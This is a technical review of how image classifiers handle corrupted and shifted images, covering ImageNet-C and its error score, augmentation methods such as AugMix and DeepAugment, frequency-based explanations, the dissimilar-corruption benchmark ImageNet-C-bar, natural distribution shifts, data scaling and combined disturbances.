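A network can become very good at recognising images with one kind of distortion and gain nothing on another kind that looks almost the same to a person. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed this by testing people and networks on the same distorted photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose a category. Twelve experiments, most with five or six participants, produced 82,880 answers.

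Three well-known networks trained on ordinary photographs performed as well as people on images with small colour changes, such as conversion to grey, but worse than people on all the other distortions. Under strong uniform noise, which adds a random amount within fixed limits to every pixel, the network ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch, each on a single distortion. The networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on, although they had gone through the training images 100 times and the people had no comparable practice. On other distortions, they were sometimes slightly better than a network trained on clean images and sometimes worse. In the clearest failure, a network trained on either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed close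 to chance on the other.

Networks trained on a wider variety of distortions still did poorly on an unfamiliar type of noise. Two networks were each trained on eight distortions. One set included salt-and-pepper noise but not uniform noise, and the other included uniform noise but not salt-and-pepper noise. Each network did well on its own eight distortions but got 11 to 14% of images right on the noise it had not seen. A network trained specifically on that noise got more than 70%.

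This result looks harsher than that of Siedel and colleagues, who found that protection against one kind of random noise mostly extended to others. Their main exception, however, was $L_0$ noise, which is another name for salt-and-pepper noise. The noise in the earlier experiment was also severe, and every image with uniform noise was grey and had only 30% of its normal contrast, so the combination may explain part of the failure on uniform noise. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) analyses the human answers from that experiment alongside networks trained on single distortions and on mixtures.

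### ImageNet-C and its error score

Since a network can simply learn the corruptions it trains on, a useful benchmark has to contain others. The usual choice is ImageNet-C, or its small-image counterpart CIFAR-10-C. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *VITA*, list its 15 corruptions in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (the random variation in how many photons reach a sensor) and impulse noise.
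- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. If $E_{c,s}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error and the mean over all corruptions are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

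Papers usually multiply the result by 100. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, so a score of 79 on that corruption means a network misclassifies about 70%. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average.

Many researchers report the plain average of the error rates on CIFAR-10-C. Others divide the error rates by those of a different reference network, or skip the division on ImageNet-C too. Scores are therefore comparable only within one study.

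### Ways to alter the training images

Researchers who use these benchmarks keep the 15 corruptions out of training and alter the training images in other ways. AutoAugment, from Ekin Cubuk and colleagues, applies a mixture of standard image operations that a search procedure selected for high accuracy on clean images. AugMix, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies short random chains of such operations, including rotations, shifts and colour changes, to copies of an image and blends the results. It also adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between versions of the same image.

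Two other methods use noise. Patch Gaussian, from Raphael Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise only inside a square patch, so the rest of the image keeps its fine detail. In adversarial noise training, from Evgenia Rusak and colleagues, a second model learns the distribution of noise that most increases the classifier's error, while the classifier learns to classify images with that noise correctly. The second model controls only the distribution, and the individual values are random, so it is a weaker adversary than the attack in ordinary adversarial training, which sets every value.

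DeepAugment, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, distorts images in ways that are hard to describe as a filter. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* that it passes each image through a network built either to enlarge pictures or to compress and restore them. Hand-written rules randomly disturb the network's weights and internal signals, so it returns a recognisable picture with odd colours, textures or edges.

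Chen and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet-C with the same network design, ResNet-50. Lower scores are better.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Fog | Contrast | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 79 | 80.6 |
| AugMix | 65 | 66 | 66 | 67 | 58 | 68.4 |
| Adversarial noise training | 39 | 73 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 63.3 |
| DeepAugment | 49 | 65 | 76 | 58 | 61 | 60.4 |

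Adversarial noise training halved the score on Gaussian noise but barely changed it on zoom blur. AugMix improved much less on noise but was the best of the four methods on zoom blur. A single average over all 15 corruptions does not show these differences, and it favours adversarial noise training because three of the corruptions are noise.

### High and low frequencies

Some augmentations also make a network worse on corruptions they don't resemble. Ford and colleagues had found that Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training both improved accuracy on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues traced this to the frequencies that each corruption affects.

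Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to the photograph it is strongest at high ones. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

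As in the medical imaging example, training with noise makes a network scale down signals that are weak compared with the noise. By the same arithmetic, a low-frequency wave with 100 times the noise's variance keeps 99% of its strength, while a high-frequency wave with a tenth of the noise's variance keeps only 9%. A network trained this way nearly ignores the high-frequency wave and any disturbance at that frequency, so it has to rely more on low frequencies, the frequencies that fog corrupts.

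Contrast is a special case. Reducing the contrast of an image $x$ with average brightness $m$ to a fraction $c$ gives $m+c(x-m)$, so the change is

$$-(1-c)(x-m).$$

A contrast change adds or subtracts a scaled copy of the picture, so it is concentrated at low frequencies, as the photograph is. Lowering the contrast also makes every detail fainter. An edge with a brightness difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.03 at a tenth of the contrast. A network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1 is likely to treat so faint a difference as noise, which probably adds to the harm.

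Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation on CIFAR-10 by adding one wave at a time to the images, always of the same size, and mapping the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the sensitivity at high frequencies and slightly increased it at the lowest. They also tested noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors on it as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

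The researchers also trained a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies, with no added noise. Compared with the ordinary network, its accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur and from 68% to 74% on shot noise. It fell from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% at reduced contrast. The filter produced the same trade-off as noise training, so the preference for low frequencies is a likely cause.

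The main comparison used CIFAR-10-C. Mean corruption error here is measured relative to an ordinarily trained network instead of AlexNet, so the ordinarily trained network scores 100 by definition.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average accuracy on corruptions | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% | 100 |
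| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 86.1% | 64 |

Adversarial training improves average accuracy but scores 108, worse than ordinary training, because its effect is uneven across corruptions. The score averages the ratio of its error to the ordinary network's error on each corruption, so added errors count for more where the ordinary network makes few. Adversarial training raises the error from 10% to 27% in fog and from 5% to 13% under brightness changes, which gives ratios of about 2.7 and 2.6. Without these two corruptions, the score would be 84.

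Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations, and it still did better than ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. Its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on clean images. However, the network trained with it was more sensitive than the ordinary one to perturbations at some frequencies.

Matching the frequencies of a corruption is not enough to protect against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the mildest and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because the low ones make up most of the picture. The noise also did not match how the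 waves in fog line up, so it formed blotches instead of a smooth veil that lowers contrast.

Noise training does not always worsen performance on fog. In the ImageNet-C comparison above, adversarial noise training improved the fog score by 7 points and the contrast score by 10.

### Similarity between augmentations and corruptions

Leaving the exact test corruption out of training can be a weak precaution if similar corruptions remain. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could apply during training except one, then tested the networks on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 68% to 93% on shot noise and from 73% to 94% on Gaussian blur, but by less than one percentage point on fog. The training set still contained speckle noise when shot noise was left out, and defocus blur when Gaussian blur was left out, but it had nothing as similar to fog.

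Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, set out to measure this kind of resemblance. In a small first experiment, networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted or rotated images did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. None of these networks had been trained on motion blur, but several slightly shifted copies of an image, overlaid, look a lot like it.

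To compare two alterations, Mintun and colleagues take an ordinarily trained classifier and read the values in its last hidden layer, just before the final decision. They describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it causes there:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

where $\hat f(x)$ stands for the hidden values for image $x$. Two alterations are similar if they move these values in similar directions by similar amounts, even when their pixels differ.

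An augmentation method produces many different alterations, so the comparison also needs a rule for whole collections. The obvious one is the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption, but it is a poor guide to error. The researchers trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and reduced the share of impulse noise step by step. The distance between the averages grew steadily, while the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero. A few relevant examples were enough. Their measure, the minimal sample distance, therefore counts only the closest augmentation:

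$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Here $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations and $c$ runs over random versions of one corruption.

Mintun and colleagues then tested whether the distance predicts error. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the $2^9=512$ subsets of nine basic operations, five geometric and four for colour. For each subset, they compared its distance from each corruption with the network's error on that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise, but it was only about 0.3 for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. The measure also revealed unexpected similarities, such as that between impulse noise and solarising, which inverts an image's bright areas. Solarising protects against impulse noise, apparently because both insert bright pixels.

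Calian and colleagues proved that an idealised version of DeepAugment learns to handle an unknown set of corruptions as the training data grow, provided that the training alterations cover those corruptions and preserve the correct label, and that the model can represent a perfect classifier. To test the coverage condition on CIFAR-10-C, they adjusted the weights of two image-processing networks, of the types DeepAugment uses, to turn clean pictures into their corrupted versions. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the outputs of the two networks averaged 0.91 and 0.84 against the corrupted pictures, with poor matches mainly for brightness and snow. The condition comes fairly close to holding for this benchmark, so a good score there is weak evidence about corruptions that the alterations do not cover.

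### Ten dissimilar corruptions

If much of the progress on ImageNet-C comes from augmentations that resemble its corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions chosen to be different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") to test this. They started with 30 new corruptions adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online. Each had ten severities, and the corrupted images were still recognisable to people.

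Choosing only the corruptions most distant from those in ImageNet-C would have favoured the most destructive ones, so the researchers assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each and required an ordinary network's average error on every set to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They then measured how far each candidate's corruptions lay from their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C, and kept the ten types that contributed most to the distance. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results of any augmentation method.

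The final ten corruptions are blue, brown, plasma and Perlin noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, concentric sine waves, a single-frequency wave, two kinds of "sparkles", and the distortion of light seen through rippling water. The four kinds of noise have more structure than the independent pixel noise in ImageNet-C; Perlin noise, for example, looks like clouds.

The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, not normalised by AlexNet's. The last column is the reduction in error on the dissimilar corruptions as a share of the reduction on ImageNet-C.

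| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

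Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions, and the baseline did not. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian is barely better than no special augmentation. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is the best on both tests and still loses almost half its advantage. (The last three percentages are approximate, because the researchers used published networks with somewhat different training.)

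Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0% and Patch Gaussian's from 17.0% to 23.8%, while the baseline's stayed at 27%. Patch Gaussian did worse than the baseline (59.5% error compared with 42.9%) on one corruption, which shifts the colour channels relative to each other as a cheap lens does.

To check whether the new set is simply harder for any good network, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to their design or to larger training sets. Three did better on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, by 2 to 3 points, and the other two did about as well or slightly worse. So the loss is specific to networks that rely on augmentation, as the similarity explanation predicts.

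The percentages depend heavily on which ten corruptions are in the set. All the methods improved on blue noise, which looks like impulse noise to people, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure may not have captured this similarity. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost identical to the baseline's 57.4%, and AugMix would have 54.3%. The strongest combination cut the error by 31 points on the single-frequency wave but by only about 2 on the harder kind of sparkles.

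Checkerboard and plasma patterns are also rare in real photographs. The test measures whether a gain carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, but it can't predict accuracy in real bad weather or under natural distribution shift. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results on synthetic corruptions will predict results on real ones only where the two look alike.

They recommend treating corruption types like any other data, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. ImageNet-C has only 15 corruption types, which makes it a tiny test set. Developers who repeatedly adjust a method to ImageNet-C can overfit to those types without training on them, so they need a second set of dissimilar corruptions that they don't use until the end.

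### The advantage of broad augmentation

AugMix and DeepAugment still reduced the error on dissimilar corruptions, which they were not designed for, by 5 to 7 points each and by more than 9 points together. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to the variety of alterations the methods produce, which makes it more likely that one will resemble a new corruption. Protection against one corruption does extend to others that look like it, so a simple shift of the image can help with a complicated blur.

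Another experiment suggests that training on a broad mix of alterations gives only slightly lower accuracy than training on those most like the test corruptions. The researchers drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on smaller selections. About 1,000 random alterations worked as well as the full method, which would normally produce around five million. Using only the closest alterations raised accuracy by about one point, while using only the most distant ones lowered it by about five.

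Whether training includes a similar alteration thus matters much more than how often that alteration appears. A developer can add many unrelated alterations and lose very little performance on the original corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their eight training distortions included nothing close enough to the noise left out of training.

Training on varied random alterations gives almost no protection against an attacker, though. On CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues attacked networks with an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy was 0.1% after AugMix, 3.5% after DeepAugment and 2.9% after both. Their own method, AdversarialAugment, disturbs an image-processing network as DeepAugment does, but searches for the disturbance that most increases the classifier's loss. Adding it to the other two methods raised accuracy under this attack to 18.6% but hardly changed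 the average error on CIFAR-10-C, which went from 8.0% to 7.8%. On ImageNet-C, the best version lowered the mean corruption error from 70.1 to 62.9. The search needs several extra passes through the networks for each batch of images, so training takes much more computation than with AugMix.

### A method from 2026 on both tests

At least one recent paper also reports results on the dissimilar corruptions. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) change the network's early filters instead of adding another augmentation. During the first part of training, they compare each filter's response to clean and altered images, keep the half that responds most consistently, and replace the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of those they kept. Training then continues as usual, with almost no extra computation.

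Mean corruption errors for some of their ImageNet networks were as follows. "Modern recipe" means stronger augmentation and better-tuned training.

| Network or training method | ImageNet-C, before → after | Dissimilar corruptions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt, modern recipe | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |
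| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |

The method improved the ImageNet-C scores of all 11 combinations of network and training in the main ImageNet comparison, by 3.7 points on average. On the dissimilar corruptions, it improved seven scores and slightly worsened four, for an average gain of 1.1 points. That is less than a third of the gain on ImageNet-C, even though the method is not itself an augmentation. It also lowered the clean accuracy of the plain ResNet-50 from 75.7% to 74.5%.

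Yang and colleagues summarise each network by its average over four benchmarks. Familiar corruption types make up half of that average, because one benchmark is ImageNet-C and another applies the same 15 corruptions to a newer set of photographs. AugMix improves the average by 2.5 points even though its score on the dissimilar corruptions gets worse.

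## Real scenes and several disturbances at once

ImageNet-C and the benchmarks modelled on it digitally alter existing photographs. A camera in use takes new pictures, in which the objects, viewpoints and light differ from those in the training set, and disturbances such as fog and a dirty lens may occur together. A high score on these benchmarks therefore does not guarantee accuracy on new pictures.

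### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary networks, 86 with some method for improving robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Their natural distribution shifts consist entirely of unmodified images. ImageNetV2, for example, is a second ImageNet test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and other sets contain video frames.

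A more accurate network usually does better on new photographs too, whether or not its designers did anything for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what its clean accuracy would predict. They plot the ordinary networks' accuracy on the shifted images against their clean accuracy and fit a line through the points. (They first convert each accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the two ends of the scale.) If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a clean accuracy of $x$, the effective robustness of a network $f$ is

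$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

On ImageNetV2, the line accounts for nearly all the variation among ordinary networks. For one very large network, trained using 300 million extra images, the line predicts a loss of 8.6 points of accuracy. The network lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

Effective robustness can rise while a network gets worse, because lower clean accuracy also lowers the shifted accuracy the network is expected to reach. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy minus that of the same network without the method. The two measures give conflicting results for adversarial training on video, in a test that counts a network as correct only if it is right on the worst of several nearly identical neighbouring frames. On one of the two video sets, the adversarially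 trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less between the single frame and its neighbours, but on average they still made more errors in this test than the same networks without adversarial training.

The robustness methods gave little or no consistent benefit on new photographs, as opposed to neighbouring frames. Success on synthetic tests also did not predict success on natural ones. Across the networks with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, which accounts for less than 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

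### Paintings and shop fronts

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with different images. Their ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error to 53.2%, although neither method was designed for paintings.

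The same methods failed on another natural shift. StreetView StoreFronts contains photographs of businesses, which a network sorts by type, and one test uses photographs from a different country than the training set. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that error rates roughly doubled on the new country and that no augmentation helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that augmentation helps with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with changes in geography.

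The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. Their negative conclusion comes mainly from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the video sets. ImageNetV2 also leaves much less room for improvement. The line predicted a loss of 8.6 points there for the large network, which is less than the 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. The groups therefore disagree about which natural shifts are representative, and neither has a random sample of them.

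### Resemblance to the training alterations

Mintun and colleagues showed that augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it. They suggested that this resemblance may also explain the conflict, but they did not test this on real images.

Most of the results fit the idea that augmentation helps when it imitates the way the test images differ from the training images. DeepAugment produces odd colours, textures and edges, which are also found in paintings. Rotations and colour changes cannot turn a French shop front into a Japanese one. ImageNetV2 has no distinctive low-level alteration for an augmentation to imitate, because its collectors were trying to reproduce the original dataset.

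Two results fit this explanation less well. First, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated with robustness on new photographs more closely than most synthetic measures did, yet networks trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. Second, an adversarially trained network with built-in denoising reached 22.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and beat its baseline by 5.7 points, although its training perturbations were small pixel changes that looked nothing like the paintings in that dataset. Training on these perturbations may have had a similar effect to training on paintings, by making the network rely less on fine texture, but an observer would not see that resemblance in the images.

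The minimal sample distance, Mintun and colleagues' measure of resemblance, is also difficult to apply to natural shifts because it needs the same image before and after an alteration. A painting of a dog has no clean original, and averaging over all photographs and all paintings of dogs would mix the effect of style with differences in pose and background. Some driving datasets come closer to providing such pairs. ACDC, which Christos Sakaridis, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool published in 2021, contains 4,006 street images taken in fog, in rain, in snow or at night, each with a picture of roughly the same place in normal conditions. For now, resemblance is a well-supported explanation for synthetic corruptions and a plausible one for natural shifts.

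### Larger and more varied training data

In Taori and colleagues' tests, only extra training data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, but a network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Cutting the usual training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged, so the number of images alone can't explain the gains, at least at that scale.

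Training sets have since grown to billions of images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on random colour changes, two kinds of geometric masks laid over the picture, objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. They call these alterations attacks, although they did not search for the worst change to each image. Their attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that an alteration turns into errors.

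On average, ten times more data lowered this rate by 3.2 percentage points. Over the whole range, a factor of about 18,000, that comes to roughly 13 points. However, models with more data also tended to have more parameters. With both in the same equation, the fit was

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

The benefit of the same increase in data then shrinks to 2 points, while the benefit of ten times more parameters is 12.5 points. This split is a rough estimate because there are only 36 models, and data and size have a correlation of 0.59. The models also differ in design and training method, which the equation does not include.

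Results on ImageNet-C vary considerably from model to model. The table gives the share of clean accuracy each model loses, averaged over corruptions applied one at a time. CLIP models learn from web images and their captions, and MetaCLIP is one way of selecting those images.

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Loss at severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 16.4% | 36.9% | 65.4% |
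| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 14 million | 7.7% | 17.7% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 2 billion | 15.0% | 35.0% | 63.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, small MetaCLIP set | 428 million | 400 million | 10.4% | 25.8% | 51.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, full MetaCLIP set | 428 million | 2.5 billion | 8.5% | 22.0% | 45.5% |
| CLIP EVA02-L/14 | 428 million | 2 billion | 5.4% | 13.2% | 29.6% |

The smaller CLIP model was trained on over 1,600 times as many images as ResNet-50 and loses nearly as much at every severity. The two MetaCLIP models are the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in data, and training on six times more images reduced the loss by about 6 points at the highest severity. The same increase helped against most of the geometric masks but made the model slightly worse on two of the polygon masks. EVA02 does much better with fewer images than the full MetaCLIP set, but it also differs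 in design and pretraining, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone. The best model overall, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected set of 142 million images.

More data helped far more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. The four large CLIP models that Zimmerli and colleagues examined in detail lost only 6 to 10% of their clean accuracy on the paintings and sketches of ImageNet-R, while a model trained on ImageNet alone lost 35%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that huge web collections already contain such pictures, but few with the noise and blur of ImageNet-C. If so, ImageNet-R is hardly a shift for these models. Their good results then support the view that variety in training helps, but are poor evidence of how the models would perform on pictures unlike anything on the web.

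### The number of combinations

All of these comparisons test one kind of change at a time, but in real conditions, several changes can occur at once. *TESTNAV* (2026), which proposes a search for harmful combinations, points out that ImageNet-C can't capture interactions because it applies each corruption separately.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 15 corruptions at five severities each, the number of ways to choose $k$ different corruptions and a severity for each is

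$$\binom{15}{k}5^k .$$

That gives 75 single conditions, 2,625 pairs and 56,875 triples. Running one network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images under every triple would take about 33 days at 1,000 images per second. Allowing any number of corruptions at once gives about 470 billion combinations.

These figures count each combination once, whatever the order of the disturbances, but order can matter. For example, blur removes much of the noise already in an image but none of the noise added afterwards. Counting each order separately gives twice as many pairs and six times as many triples. In a real camera the order is mostly fixed, since fog lies in front of the lens, the sensor adds noise afterwards, and compression comes last. A developer can therefore leave out many orderings, but there are still far too many conditions to test them all.

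### What to expect from two disturbances

A combined condition is nearly always harder than either of its parts, so a lower score proves little by itself. A common baseline assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. If a network keeps 90% of its clean accuracy in fog and 85% under blur, it should keep

$$0.90\times0.85=0.765,$$

or 76.5%, under both. A lower result suggests that the disturbances interact, meaning that each makes the other more harmful.

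However, failures are rarely independent, because a small or half-hidden object is hard to recognise both in fog and under blur. Suppose that, among the images the network recognises when they are clear, it fails on a combined image exactly when it fails on that image in fog alone or under blur alone. If the fog failures are all among the blur failures, the network still recognises 85% of these images. If the two groups don't overlap, it recognises 75%. A result below 75% therefore proves that the network fails on some combined images even though it recognises them in fog alone and under blur alone. A result of 78% is above the baseline, but there may still be an interaction if most failures were shared.

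Robotics researchers have begun to measure such gaps. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) records which disturbances are present in each run of a simulated robot task and defines a statistical gap that is negative when two disturbances together make the task harder than their separate effects would predict. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) instead subtracts the success rate under the worst single disturbance from the rate under the combination, and notes that a negative value doesn't prove that the disturbances interact.

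Some of the study's results suggest that disturbances do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. Two pairs and one triple of disturbances reduced success rates to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although success rates under each disturbance alone were between 69.6% and 99.2%. If the disturbances had caused failures independently, at least 48% of runs would have succeeded under each pair and at least 34% under the triple. Combined disturbances may well affect image classifiers less, because a robot acts over many steps and one early mistake can ruin the rest.

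### Training on single corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested whether image classifiers can handle combinations of corruptions after learning each one separately. They trained networks on clean images and on six corruptions, one at a time: lower contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, 90-degree rotation and a swirl. Then they tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions, in various orders. They used images of handwritten characters in 47 classes, CIFAR-10 images in ten classes, and images of the faces of 388 people.

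The networks were nearly as accurate on images with any one alteration as on clean images. With two alterations they were less accurate but far above chance, and with three they still did fairly well. With five or six they rarely beat chance, though such images are hard for anyone to recognise.

Pairs of disturbances are more informative about the networks, because some pairs lose no information. Inverting the colours and rotating the image can both be undone exactly, and the network had learned to handle each. It still didn't reach its clean accuracy on any pair. At least part of the lost accuracy is therefore due to what the network had learned, and better cameras would not recover that part.

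Mason and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first added a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for giving the same image similar internal values under different alterations. This trains directly for stability, but it helped only slightly. Networks whose internal values were more alike across single alterations did not generally do better on combinations, with a partial exception on CIFAR-10. AugMix's extra penalty has a similar purpose, so its success on single corruptions doesn't show that it helps with combinations.

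The second remedy trains a separate module to undo each alteration inside the network. For a blurred and inverted image, the researchers switch on the modules for blur and inversion. This gave the highest average accuracy in nearly every comparison. But someone has to tell the network which alterations are present, and that can't be counted on with a camera on a road. The results also varied a lot between training runs, mainly because the modules ended up in different places in the network. The main figures come from the one run out of three that the researchers picked as the most instructive. In another run, the modules did substantially worse on faces.

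### Training on combinations

The obvious alternative is to put combinations into the training set. *Instant Video Models* (2025) describes the drawback, which is that developers must know all the corruptions in advance. It proposes joining ready-made components without further training. Each component steadies a video network against one corruption by mixing its current internal signal with the signal from the previous frame:

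$$\tilde z_t=\beta_t z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,\tilde z_{t-1}.$$

A small controller sets the weight $\beta_t$ for each frame. To handle two corruptions, the first component passes its output to the second. Such components can interact, just as the corruptions do. When the controllers read the network's internal signals, one component disturbed the other, and the pair worked as intended only after the developers removed the controllers' access to those signals.

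*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) generates images that combine several changes. It first trains networks that each apply one natural change, such as darkening, to any picture. Applying two of these networks in sequence produces images with both changes, for example photographs of house numbers with low brightness and low contrast. The classifier then trains on these images. This avoids collecting pictures of rare combinations, but it still requires enough examples of each separate change and assumes that real changes combine in the same way as the generated ones.

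Developers may not need every combination. Mintun and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the training alterations need to resemble a given corruption. Training on a random mixture of the 2,625 pairs, with each pair appearing only rarely, might therefore be enough, though this is an inference from tests on single corruptions.

Zimmerli and colleagues' study gives some direct evidence on changes in several properties at once. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on pictures behind masks of faint, coloured polygons. Training on one mask protected against masks with more-sided polygons, different spacing or a different angle. An ordinary network lost 39% and 47% of its correct answers on two new shapes, while every fine-tuned network lost less than 16%. Fine-tuning also protected against a mask with both a different shape and twice the opacity. On ten easy classes behind this mask,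 the ordinary network got 26% right, a network fine-tuned on a single mask got 87%, and six people averaged 93%.

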